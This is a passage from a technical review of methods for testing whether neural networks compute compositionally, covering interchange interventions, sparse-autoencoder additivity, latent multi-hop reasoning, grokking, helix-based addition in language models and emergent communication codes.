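*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. Even a complicated mapping gives a way to control the network, which the paper considers enough for a minimal sense of "implements". A good explanation has to do more, because people usually want to predict how a network will handle new inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A mapping that works only for the inputs used to fit it does not support that kind of prediction.

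On this view, the mapping should use representations that are native to the network. Linear mappings are a reasonable first choice because later layers can easily read information stored linearly. The paper also cites evidence that linear mappings can help predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. But linearity is not always the right restriction. Some small recurrent networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its length to store the symbol's position, so no rotation can separate the two. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that the right restriction will vary with the system and the task.

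For arithmetic, one could fit the mapping on some pairs of addends, such as 4+5 and 2+7, and test it on held-out pairs, such as 3+6. If replacing the sum in (1+3)/2 with the one from (3+6)/3 still gives 4.5, the mapping cannot have memorised what to do with 3+6.

### Linear mappings that invent a variable

Restricting the mapping to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear mapping can make a variable appear to exist by joining two unrelated directions: a discriminative direction, along which inputs fall into two groups, and a steering direction, along which a push changes the output.

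In their thought experiment, a model completes "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with a verb. Its vectors have two entries. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. The second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive ones "are". Both subjects are singular, so the vectors might be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the model correctly answers "is" for both.

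Exchanging the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) adds (1, 1) to the man's vector, making it (0, 0.5), so the model answers "are". The exchange itself has converted a difference in gender into a change in the verb, which makes the model look as if it follows a rule that women take plural verbs.

The same pattern appeared in a real model doing arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions, and a natural hypothesis is that it computes a variable for whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. The sum 27+64 = 91 needs a carry, but 18+11 = 29 does not. If the hypothesis is right, copying the "no carry" value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations. Sutter and colleagues added a small linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates, and copying the value then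 worked well.

To see how the mapping did this, the study moved the model's vectors around the plane formed by those two coordinates. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but moving the vectors along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. Removing the plane lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. This small drop is not conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a removal. But the same carry signal could shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which would not be expected from the rule for addition.

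For comparison, they fitted the same kind of mapping to subject-verb agreement in number, a rule that language models do follow. Here the vectors for ordinary sentences already lay in the regions that produced the right verbs, and the two directions were not perpendicular.

This mapping did not find a carry variable in Llama, but Llama may still have one. Researchers also disagree about how much the problem matters. Makelov and colleagues described a narrower version in 2024, in which the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses such directions is not necessarily misleading.

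A control with an invented rule would help settle individual cases. For (x₁+x₂)/x₃, one could fit a second mapping to a rule that adds 1 to the answer whenever x₁ is even. If exchanges for this rule work as well as exchanges of the sum, high interchange accuracy for the sum is weak evidence that the network computes x₁+x₂.

### Removing a subroutine from the weights

A compositional network might also keep the steps of a task in separate sets of weights. If so, removing the weights for one step should leave the other steps working. *Break It Down* tested this in 2023 on image networks and a small language model.

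In the image task, the network had to find the odd one out among four pictures. Three of them showed two shapes that touched, with one inside the other, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task with separate detectors for "inside" and "contact", or with a single template for the combination. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a network on the full task. The networks included in the analysis all reached over 99% accuracy.
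2. Freeze its weights and search for a small subset of them that can judge "inside" while ignoring "contact".
3. Test this subnetwork on problems where the odd picture fails only "inside" and on problems where it fails only "contact".
4. Remove the subnetwork from the original network and repeat both tests.

If the detectors are separate, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" and the remaining network should do better on "contact". If the network has only a combined template, neither should show a difference.

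The differences were generally in the direction expected if the networks had separate detectors, but some were more convincing than others. In one type of image network trained on a rule about number and contact, the weights for contact formed a small, separable subnetwork, while those for number were more diffuse. In the language model BERT-Small, which learned rules about grammatical agreement, the subnetworks were more consistently separable if the model had first been trained on ordinary text. Pretraining did not have this effect in the image networks.

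Searching for a subnetwork is a kind of training, because choosing which weights to keep can produce an ability that the network did not have. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick therefore repeated their search in networks with random weights. All but three of their results differed significantly from this control, and the result for number was one of the three.

The design also suits some rules better than others. The network can judge "inside" and "contact" independently and in parallel. But in (1+3)/2, division needs the result of the addition, so removing the weights for addition will spoil the answer even if the two steps are separate. An arithmetic version would have to test the remaining network on problems such as 4/2, which need division but no addition.

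### Do networks reuse the same weights?

A network can dedicate some weights to addition and still learn addition several times. It might use one set of weights for the sum in (1+3)/2 and another for the sum in 8/(1+3). It would compute 1+3 in both cases, but improving one set would not improve the other.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber examined this in 2021 with a similar search for subnetworks, which *Break It Down* summarises. In a network trained on both addition and multiplication, they found different subnetworks for the two operations. They also looked for subnetworks that solved particular portions of two larger datasets: a set of navigation commands and the Mathematics Dataset, which Russin and colleagues had used to train their transformers. These subnetworks often failed on other portions of the same dataset. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks do not combine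 subroutines flexibly enough for full compositional generalisation.

Lepori and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The earlier study looked for weights that solved a portion of the data, not for weights that performed one operation wherever it occurred, such as a general "repeat" subnetwork that turns "jump twice" into two jumps. A subnetwork for one portion may contain a reusable "repeat" step along with weights that are useful only for that portion. Both studies used small networks by current standards, so they are better evidence about what training can produce than about today's language models.

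### Depth and connectivity

One possible reason networks are only partly compositional is that their size and shape make compositional solutions hard to reach. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. The main targets were a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites. The networks that evolved there seem to contain reusable parts, such as features that draw both halves of a symmetrical picture.

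The researchers scored each network by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, compared each new picture with the original. The score is the share of nonzero weights that can change without altering what the picture shows.

Ordinary training produced tangled networks. Repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, and retraining what was left, gave networks that scored at least 0.05 on every picture. Better training algorithms raised the scores. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored 0, so which connections remained seemed to matter more than how many.

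The optimal depth fell in a narrow range that differed between pictures. For the skull it was 12 layers, and the researchers judged that the reusable structure disappeared with 11 or 13. One explanation is that a network with too few layers cannot fit the necessary sequence of steps, while one with too many can spread copies of the same step over several layers. A single network trained to draw all three pictures also showed no such structure.

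The judge is a weak point in this study. Do and colleagues count a weight as compositional if the judge answers "Yes", which is supposed to mean that the picture still shows the same thing. But the prompt they print asks whether there is a meaningful change, so "Yes" would mean the opposite. Elsewhere they treat meaningful changes as a sign of compositionality, so it is unclear which property the score measures. Even if "Yes" does mean that the picture still shows the same thing, a weight could pass because it has little effect.

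In a separate experiment that did not need the judge, networks had to add together up to three striped patterns, and the researchers checked whether individual neurons responded to individual patterns. This happened most often at the predicted width of six neurons per layer and became rarer in wider networks. The effect of depth was less sharp than predicted.

Their theory is that compositional solutions make up a shrinking share of all good solutions as a network grows. They also claim that this share approaches 1 at the best size, which would leave training almost no alternative. But their own estimate for three parts is about 0.3%. The theory may explain why larger networks move away from compositional solutions, but it doesn't yet explain why training finds them at the best size.

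### Do the effects of parts add up?

The methods so far test one proposed part at a time. Researchers also want to know whether they can predict the effect of changing several parts together from the effects of changing each one alone. This question often arises with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature, and feature i contributes zᵢdᵢ to the vector, where dᵢ is its direction and zᵢ is its strength for a given prompt.

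Although the contributions add up within the vector, their effects on the output may not. For example, later layers might respond the same way to either of two features, so removing one would have no effect while the other remains. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far such effects are from being additive.

For each prompt, the experiment used the 16 most active features at one layer. Each trial kept some of these features, removed the rest and left everything else in the layer's activation vector unchanged. The remaining layers were then run to obtain a measure of the model's behaviour, such as how much higher it scored the correct verb than the incorrect one. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets, so the experiment sampled 384 per prompt, using 256 to fit an approximation and 128 to test it.

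Write g(S) for the response when the model keeps the features in subset S. The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of variation that the best approximation misses:

$$\text{SAR}_r=\frac{\min_a\,\text{average of }[g(S)-a(S)]^2}{\text{variance of }g(S)}$$

The approximation a is a sum of terms, each depending on at most r features. With r = 1, every feature has its own fixed effect, so SAR₁ is an unexplained share for additive separability. Setting r = 2 adds a term for each pair of features.

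If each feature has an independent 50% chance of staying in, the residual consists entirely of interactions. For features i and j, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}=g(\text{both})-g(i\text{ only})-g(j\text{ only})+g(\text{neither})$$

averaged over all choices for the other features. Pairs then account for

$$\text{SAR}_1-\text{SAR}_2=\frac{1}{16\times\text{variance of }g}\sum_{i<j}\Delta_{ij}^2$$

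For the coloured shapes with an interaction of 4 and a variance of 11.25, this gives the same 9% as before.

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. At the main layers they studied, the median SAR₁ ranged from about 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained most of the variation. The residual was usually higher at earlier layers, where more of the computation remained.

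### Is it the features or the model?

A low residual could mean that the later layers respond almost linearly to any change in this part of the vector. To check, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with rotated versions that spanned the same space and had the same sum, but each mixed several of the original features. If the original features had no special status, the rotated versions should have given an equally low residual.

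The original features had a lower median residual than their rotated versions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.0218 for the original features and 0.1196 for the rotated versions. Some other differences were tiny. When Mistral compared two numbers, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the original features had the lower residual on only 54% of the prompts.

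The residual also depends on the size of the intervention. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine combinations. This is expected if the later layers are smooth, since most smooth functions are nearly linear over a small enough range. Two residuals are therefore comparable only if the interventions are of similar size.

### Combining changes to steer a model

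Separate effects predicted the results much less accurately when the researchers added features to steer a model's behaviour. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 features, each from a different layer, that an earlier study had used to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. The unexplained share of the variation in accuracy was 0.64 using separate effects alone and 0.39 when the effects of pairs were included.

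Much of the features' effect thus depended on which others were present. However, these figures are prediction errors on combinations left out of the fit, so they include estimation error as well as true interactions. In a smaller test with 384 combinations, the share for separate effects was 0.78. Including pairs lowered the unexplained share from 0.92 to 0.57 in chemistry but raised it from 0.77 to 0.93 in law, and the share rose at least slightly in five of the 14 subjects. Each subject had only 100 questions, so some of these differences may be noise.

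### Why additive effects are not the same as following a rule

Ma and colleagues prove that SAR₁ is exactly zero whenever the rest of the computation is linear, apart from an added constant, whatever the features represent. Suppose a network retrieves a vector storing the answer to (1+3)/2 from a lookup table, and the last layer reads the answer out linearly. However that vector is divided into contributions, their effects will be perfectly additive, although the network never computed 1+3.

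A network that follows the rule, however, may have to produce interactions, since the effect of changing the divisor depends on the sum. Suppose we raise the sum in (1+3)/2 from 4 to 6 inside the network and lower the divisor from 2 to 1. The first change alone would raise the answer from 2 to 3, and the second alone would raise it from 2 to 4. Adding both increases to the original answer gives 5, but the correct answer is 6.

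The residual is still useful when combining several edits to a model, because it shows how well the separate effects predict the combined effect. It usually can't test whether the model follows a rule, because SAE features come from the model's activity rather than from the constituents of a rule, so there is no correct interaction to compare with the measured one. Arithmetic does provide one, because the rule predicts the exact answers after exchanging the sum, the divisor, and both together.

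## Telling a mixture of methods from a blend

An average score halfway between holistic and compositional could come from a blend, in which the network only partly separates the parts of every problem, or from a mixture, in which it solves some problems by parts and others whole. Because the average can hide this difference, it is useful to score exchanges of the sum one problem at a time.

### Two networks with the same average

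Suppose we replace the sum inside two networks, A and B, while they work on four problems. The score for each problem is how far the answer moves towards the one the rule predicts:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{new answer}-\text{original answer}}{\text{predicted answer}-\text{original answer}}$$

| Problem | New sum | Original answer | Predicted answer | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
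| (1+3)/2 | 9 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| (3+5)/4 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| (4+5)/3 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| (2+4)/1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Network A scores 0.5 on each of four problems, while network B scores 1 on the first two and 0 on the last two. Both average 0.5, but a histogram of the individual scores has a single peak at 0.5 for A and peaks at 0 and 1 for B. Only B's scores differ between problems, so the obvious next step for B is to find out what distinguishes the first two problems from the last two, such as how often they occurred in training.

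A histogram can also make a blend look like a mixture when a language model outputs a single token, because the model can't give an answer halfway between two others. A half-strength effect may then change the answer to some problems and not to others. Measuring the change in the predicted token's score, instead of whether the answer changes, avoids this.

Noise can also spread the scores out, so it helps to try several new sums on each problem. If (1+3)/2 always scores near 1 and (4+5)/3 always scores near 0, the difference comes from the problems rather than from noise.

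Even a uniform 0.5 could come from a network that fully computes the sum. Network A might hold two exact copies of the sum and average them. In (1+3)/2, exchanging one copy's 4 for a 9 makes the average 6.5, and half of that is 3.25. This explanation also fits A's other three answers, and exchanging both copies would test it.

### The compositionality gap

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked at individual examples in language models, using 18 tasks that apply one function and then another. In one, the model receives a book's title and has to give the author's birth year, so *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* leads to John Boyne and then to 1971. Other tasks include translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten worked examples but no description of the task.

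They first measured the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues had described in 2022. The gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets both steps right separately. If a model can do both steps for 50 books but answers only 30 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 40%.

For the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. The next table gives results for a wider range of models on four of the tasks.

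| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and Llama 3 did not improve from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their smaller gaps provide little evidence about what a model can combine internally.

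Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because a model can fail to work out from the examples which two steps to apply. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a gap remained, but it shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

### Detecting the intermediate answer

The gap concerns failures, so to find out how the models succeed, Khandelwal and Pavlick took the combined questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly and used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer. At every layer and every position in the question, they ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary and recorded the rank of the intermediate answer's first token. Each example's score is the highest reciprocal rank at any layer and position, which is 1 if the token ranked first and 1/10 if it ranked tenth.

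Results were almost uniform on some tasks. The antonym nearly always appeared first when the model translated an antonym, but the director almost never did when the model gave the birth year of a film's director. Scores were more evenly spread for adding 100 and doubling. Overall, 82% of the examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and the figure for four other models was between 77% and 85%. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models use a mix of compositional and direct processing.

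The 82% is weaker evidence of a mixture than it seems, because the middle of this scale covers only ranks 3 to 10. If the ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, with no clusters, close to 90% of examples would still fall outside the middle, though most would be at the low end. The contrast between antonyms and film directors is better evidence, since nearly all examples of one task fall at one end and nearly all examples of the other fall at the opposite end.

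The lens can also miss an intermediate answer, especially when researchers check only for the first token of a name, such as "Martin" for Martin Scorsese.

Across tasks, the presence of an intermediate answer accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). Averaged over all examples, the intermediate answer was clearer when the final answer was right, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this mainly to an imbalance in the data. Within individual tasks, the intermediate answer was often just as clear when the final answer was wrong.

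### Why some tasks seem to skip a step

The geometry of the model's vectors was a better predictor. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it as an input, and an unembedding, the vector the model uses to score it as an output. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding the same vector to the embedding of every input in a task would give a result close to the unembedding of the correct answer. They fitted this vector on 100 examples and tested it on the rest.

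The better this worked, the less often the intermediate answer appeared, with an r² of 0.65 across the 12 tasks that had enough correct answers. A proposed explanation is that pretraining gives some two-step relations a simple form that the model can apply directly, and that the model uses separate steps for the others.

The result depends on the method used to decode the intermediate answer. With a second method, which runs the vector through more of the model, r² fell to 0.30. The fixed vector may also work for birth years for a simpler reason. Llama 3 splits 1942 into the tokens 194 and 2, and the fit used only the first, so it had to predict only the decade. If the tokens for recent decades have similar vectors, a constant prediction would do fairly well without using the film's title. Comparing the fit with such a constant would show how much the title contributes.

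Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about causal claims, and their own interventions support that caution. They copied the vector with the clearest intermediate answer from one task into another task with the same first step. For example, one run translated a word's antonym into German, and they copied its vector into a run that translated a different word's antonym into Spanish. If the vector carried only the first word's antonym, the model should prefer the Spanish translation of that antonym.

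On average, the measure for the original answer fell by 0.95, but the measure for the predicted answer rose by only 0.20. The measure for the German translation of the new antonym rose by 0.24, so the vector also carried information about the German task. The effects were smaller for questions about products and companies. When the vector from a problem that involved adding 10 and doubling was inserted into one that involved adding 100 and doubling, the intervention mainly promoted the complete answer to the first problem. The causal evidence is therefore weakest for arithmetic, and Khandelwal and Pavlick note that models may solve those tasks by methods their study did not cover.

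### Two-step recall without shortcuts

When a question is about real facts, a model may also have seen the first item and the final answer together in training, and can then skip the step between them. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder. They found evidence of both steps in more than 80% of prompts for some types of relation, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Only the first step improved with model size.

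Invented facts remove this shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts that could not have occurred in their earlier training. Without writing out the steps, the models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. Since the models could not have memorised the answers, the successes are strong evidence of composition. The failures show that whether a model composes can depend on how it learned each fact.

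Shortcuts also occur in arithmetic. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that treated operations as if their order didn't matter, even when it did. This worked on problems with a fixed layout, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the premises.

Recent models are much better at two-step recall than those of 2024. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions combining real facts that rarely occur together, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?" Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Gemini was tested with meaningless filler after each question, which raised its two-step score from 46% to 60%. There is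 a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because its reasoning could not be switched off directly.

Gemini 3 Pro was much better at adding two recalled numbers than at using the sum to recall another fact. It got 89% right when it had to add numbers such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, but only 36% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it has to compute their sum before it can look up the element.

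*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* puts the limit at roughly two or three steps for GPT-5.6 Sol and four or five for GPT-6 Astra when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare. Smaller models remain far behind. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, read three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. They then had to combine two of these sentences to give someone's birth year. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and no design reliably did better. Standard transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

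In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small transformers on chains of facts with two, three and four steps. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers needed grew linearly.

### Training far past memorisation

In small networks trained from scratch, researchers can watch one method replace another. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented a world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 single facts and on 273,600 two-step facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The two-step facts were built from only 95% of the single facts, called familiar facts here. The remaining 2,000, called isolated facts, appeared only on their own.

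After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned over 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new two-step questions about familiar facts had reached at most 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it for around 50 times as long, and accuracy on these questions rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, the network showed no sign of success even after 2 million steps.

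Storage requirements can explain the delayed switch. Memorising every fact separately takes 313,600 entries, while looking up two facts in sequence takes at most 80,000, or two copies of each single fact. The network memorises first, but training also penalises large weights, which eventually favours the method that needs less storage. With 18 two-step facts for every familiar single fact, instead of 7.2, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished learning the training data.

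The model needs two copies of a fact because its layers run in a fixed order. For "Barack's wife was born in", the lower layers identify Michelle by layer 5, at the position of "wife". The upper layers then combine Michelle with "born in" to look up the year. The upper layers have their own weights, so they cannot use a fact stored in the lower layers. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if it has occurred as a second step, and isolated facts never have.

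Wang and colleagues supported this explanation with a second task, in which the network compares two entities' ages. The network can look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so one copy is enough. After long training, it also succeeded with isolated facts.

### Which facts a network can combine

If the explanation is right, an isolated fact should cause trouble only when it is the second step. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two positions separately and found this pattern. Zhang and colleagues also trained a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same four layers twice.

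| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | succeeds after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Familiar | improves later | 97% |
| Familiar | Isolated | fails | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | fails | 84% |

The standard transformer is a clear case of a mixture, but its average score could easily hide that. If a test drew the second fact at random from all 40,000, only 5% of questions would use an isolated fact there, so a network could fail all of them and still score about 95%. Ye and colleagues made the boundary clearer by removing particular familiar facts from the second position during training. The network then failed on new questions that used those facts second, but still succeeded on questions that used them first.

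According to Zhang and colleagues, when the network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers have already found the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up isolated facts. When the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on isolated facts, with vectors from inside the network as input, performance improved substantially on the questions the network had been getting wrong.

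Looping removes the need for a second copy, because the layers that look up the first fact also look up the second. Looping also makes an intermediate answer resemble an input. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one. The gains were smaller in other settings. With natural-language facts, accuracy was between 62% and 79% when the second fact was isolated. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* also hypothesises that looping favours hidden multi-step reasoning because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers.

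In arithmetic, a network with the same failure could divide a 4 in the input but not a 4 that it has just computed.

### An intermediate answer that the network does not use

These networks also show why the logit lens alone is not enough to establish a mixture. While the network was still memorising, Ye and colleagues could decode the intermediate entity in 92.1% of cases built on familiar first facts, so most of these examples would count as compositional by the lens alone. But when they copied the entity's vector into another question, the network almost never gave the answer that the copied entity implied. It began to do so only once it could answer new questions.

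The network processes text from left to right, so its vector at "wife" is the same whether the question ends there or continues with "born in". Training on single facts requires Michelle to be available at that position, so the intermediate entity is visible even if the network answers the longer question from memory.

As the network began to generalise, its vectors for an entity became more alike across the different facts that led to that entity. Zhang and colleagues replaced the intermediate entity's vector with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, but later it did not. The change coincided with higher accuracy on new questions. The network had started to treat different facts leading to the same entity as equivalent, just as a compositional network treats 1+3 and 2+2 as equivalent.

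High accuracy on new questions can also arise without a visible intermediate answer. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that reuse their layers, and gave some of them extra examples that used each isolated fact as the second step. Accuracy on the test questions rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the lens did not show the correct intermediate entity in the middle layers. They call this "fake grokking".

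The lens might have missed the entity, but a second test also separated the two kinds of network. He and colleagues taught both kinds 2,000 new facts. Networks with a visible intermediate answer could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but not as the second. The "fake grokked" networks memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones in either position. The two kinds of network had therefore learned different methods, despite similar accuracy on the original questions.

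### Adding by rotation

A low or middling score has another possible cause. The network may follow an orderly rule that the experimenter didn't test. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a point on several circles at once, together with a position along a line. They call this shape a generalised helix. On a circle with period T, the number a has the coordinates

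$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, one adds their angles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark use an existing name for the method, the Clock algorithm.

One example is 29+64. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 29 lies at 324 degrees, the same place as 9, and 64 lies at 144 degrees. The angles add up to 468 degrees, one full turn plus 108 degrees, so the last digit is 3. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 104.4 and 230.4 degrees. Their sum, 334.8 degrees, corresponds to 93, and the linear part distinguishes 93 from 193.

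Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the large circle, so a small error there would change the last digit. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. A network can therefore get the approximate size of the answer from the large circle and the line, and in parallel get the exact last digit from a smaller circle, without having to represent a carry.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first number and then inserted the vector for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions along which the vectors varied most and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the helix is not so flexible that it would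 fit any data.

The helix was a less complete description for some other tasks, doing worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a rival account of addition from Nikankin and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that language models rely on many heuristics in individual neurons instead of a single algorithm.

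If a network does add by rotation, some of the usual measures will give misleading results. Suppose a vector represents the last digit of a+b as one of ten evenly spaced points on a circle, and a and b can each be any digit from 0 to 9. For any fixed a, the ten values of b put the vector at each point once, so its average is the centre of the circle. The same is true for any fixed b. Neither digit has a separate effect, so the best additive approximation explains none of the variation, even though grouping the same vectors by the sum explains all of it.

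Distances would be misleading too. On a circle of radius 1, the vectors for sums that differ by 1 are 0.62 apart, those for sums that differ by 5 are 2 apart, and those for sums that differ by 9 are again 0.62 apart. A correlation between these distances and the differences in the sums would understate how precisely the network represents the sums.

Rotation could also explain why Sutter and colleagues' mapping did not find a genuine carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B.

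An exchange can separate the two rules. Suppose we change only the small circles for 29 while the network computes 29+64, so that they represent a last digit of 1. If the network adds column by column, it is now in effect adding 21 and 64 and should answer 85. If it uses the Clock algorithm, the small circles give a last digit of 5, but the large circle and the line still give a sum of about 93, so it should answer 95, the nearest number ending in 5.

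## Checking whether the score predicts success on new inputs

Researchers measure compositionality largely because they expect a more compositional network to do better on new inputs. Russin and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since the network with the higher correlation for a partial result was sometimes less accurate. To test it directly, researchers need to score many networks trained on the same task and compare the scores with the networks' accuracy on held-out combinations.

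### Languages that networks invent

Some of the clearest tests come from research on emergent languages, the codes that networks develop when they have to communicate. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, trained pairs of networks to play a communication game. The Sender receives an object with two to four attributes, such as colour and shape, and produces a short message in arbitrary symbols. The Receiver gets only the message and has to name every attribute. Each pair trained on 90% of the possible objects and was tested on the other 10%. For example, a pair might train on blue triangles and red circles, then be tested on a blue circle.

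The researchers scored the languages in three ways:

- Topographic similarity is the Spearman correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ.
- Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message is informative about only one attribute.
- Bag-of-symbols disentanglement is the equivalent for symbols whose meaning does not depend on their position.

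The formula for positional disentanglement is

$$\text{posdis}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1)-I(s_j;a_2)}{H(s_j)}$$

L is the length of the message, and H measures how unpredictable the symbol at position j is. The term I measures how much of that unpredictability disappears once an attribute is known. The symbol is most informative about attribute a₁ and second most informative about a₂.

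Suppose the objects are red or blue and circles or squares, all equally common. If the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, the score is 1. Now suppose the second symbol is instead A for red circles and blue squares, and B for the other two. The two symbols together still identify every object, but the second alone gives no information about colour or shape, so it contributes 0 and the score falls to 0.5.

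The languages generalised almost perfectly when there were enough possible objects, but the scores did not predict which languages would do so. Accuracy on new objects correlated significantly with at least one score in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as would occur by chance when testing three scores at the 1% level. Most settings had ten or fewer runs, so a correlation had to be about 0.8 to count as significant. Even so, if there were a moderate correlation in every setting, more than four should have passed that threshold. A bigger limitation is that nearly all languages were accurate in the largest settings, so there was little variation to predict.

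Languages with a high positional score usually had high accuracy on new objects. Among those scoring above 0.5, 90% reached an accuracy of over 80%. The figure was 50% for the bag-of-symbols score and only 11% for topographic similarity. This comparison pools all the settings, so differences in the number of objects may explain part of it. A low positional score was a poor predictor of accuracy. In one setting, languages with over 98% accuracy had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

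One of these languages shows how a partly compositional code can generalise. Its messages had three symbols for two attributes with 100 values each. The researchers tested each symbol by shuffling the others between messages. The third symbol alone let the Receiver identify the first attribute 89% of the time, and the second symbol alone let it identify the second attribute 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy on the corresponding attribute to 100%. The second and third positions used only 96 and 98 different symbols, too few for 100 values, so the first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguities.

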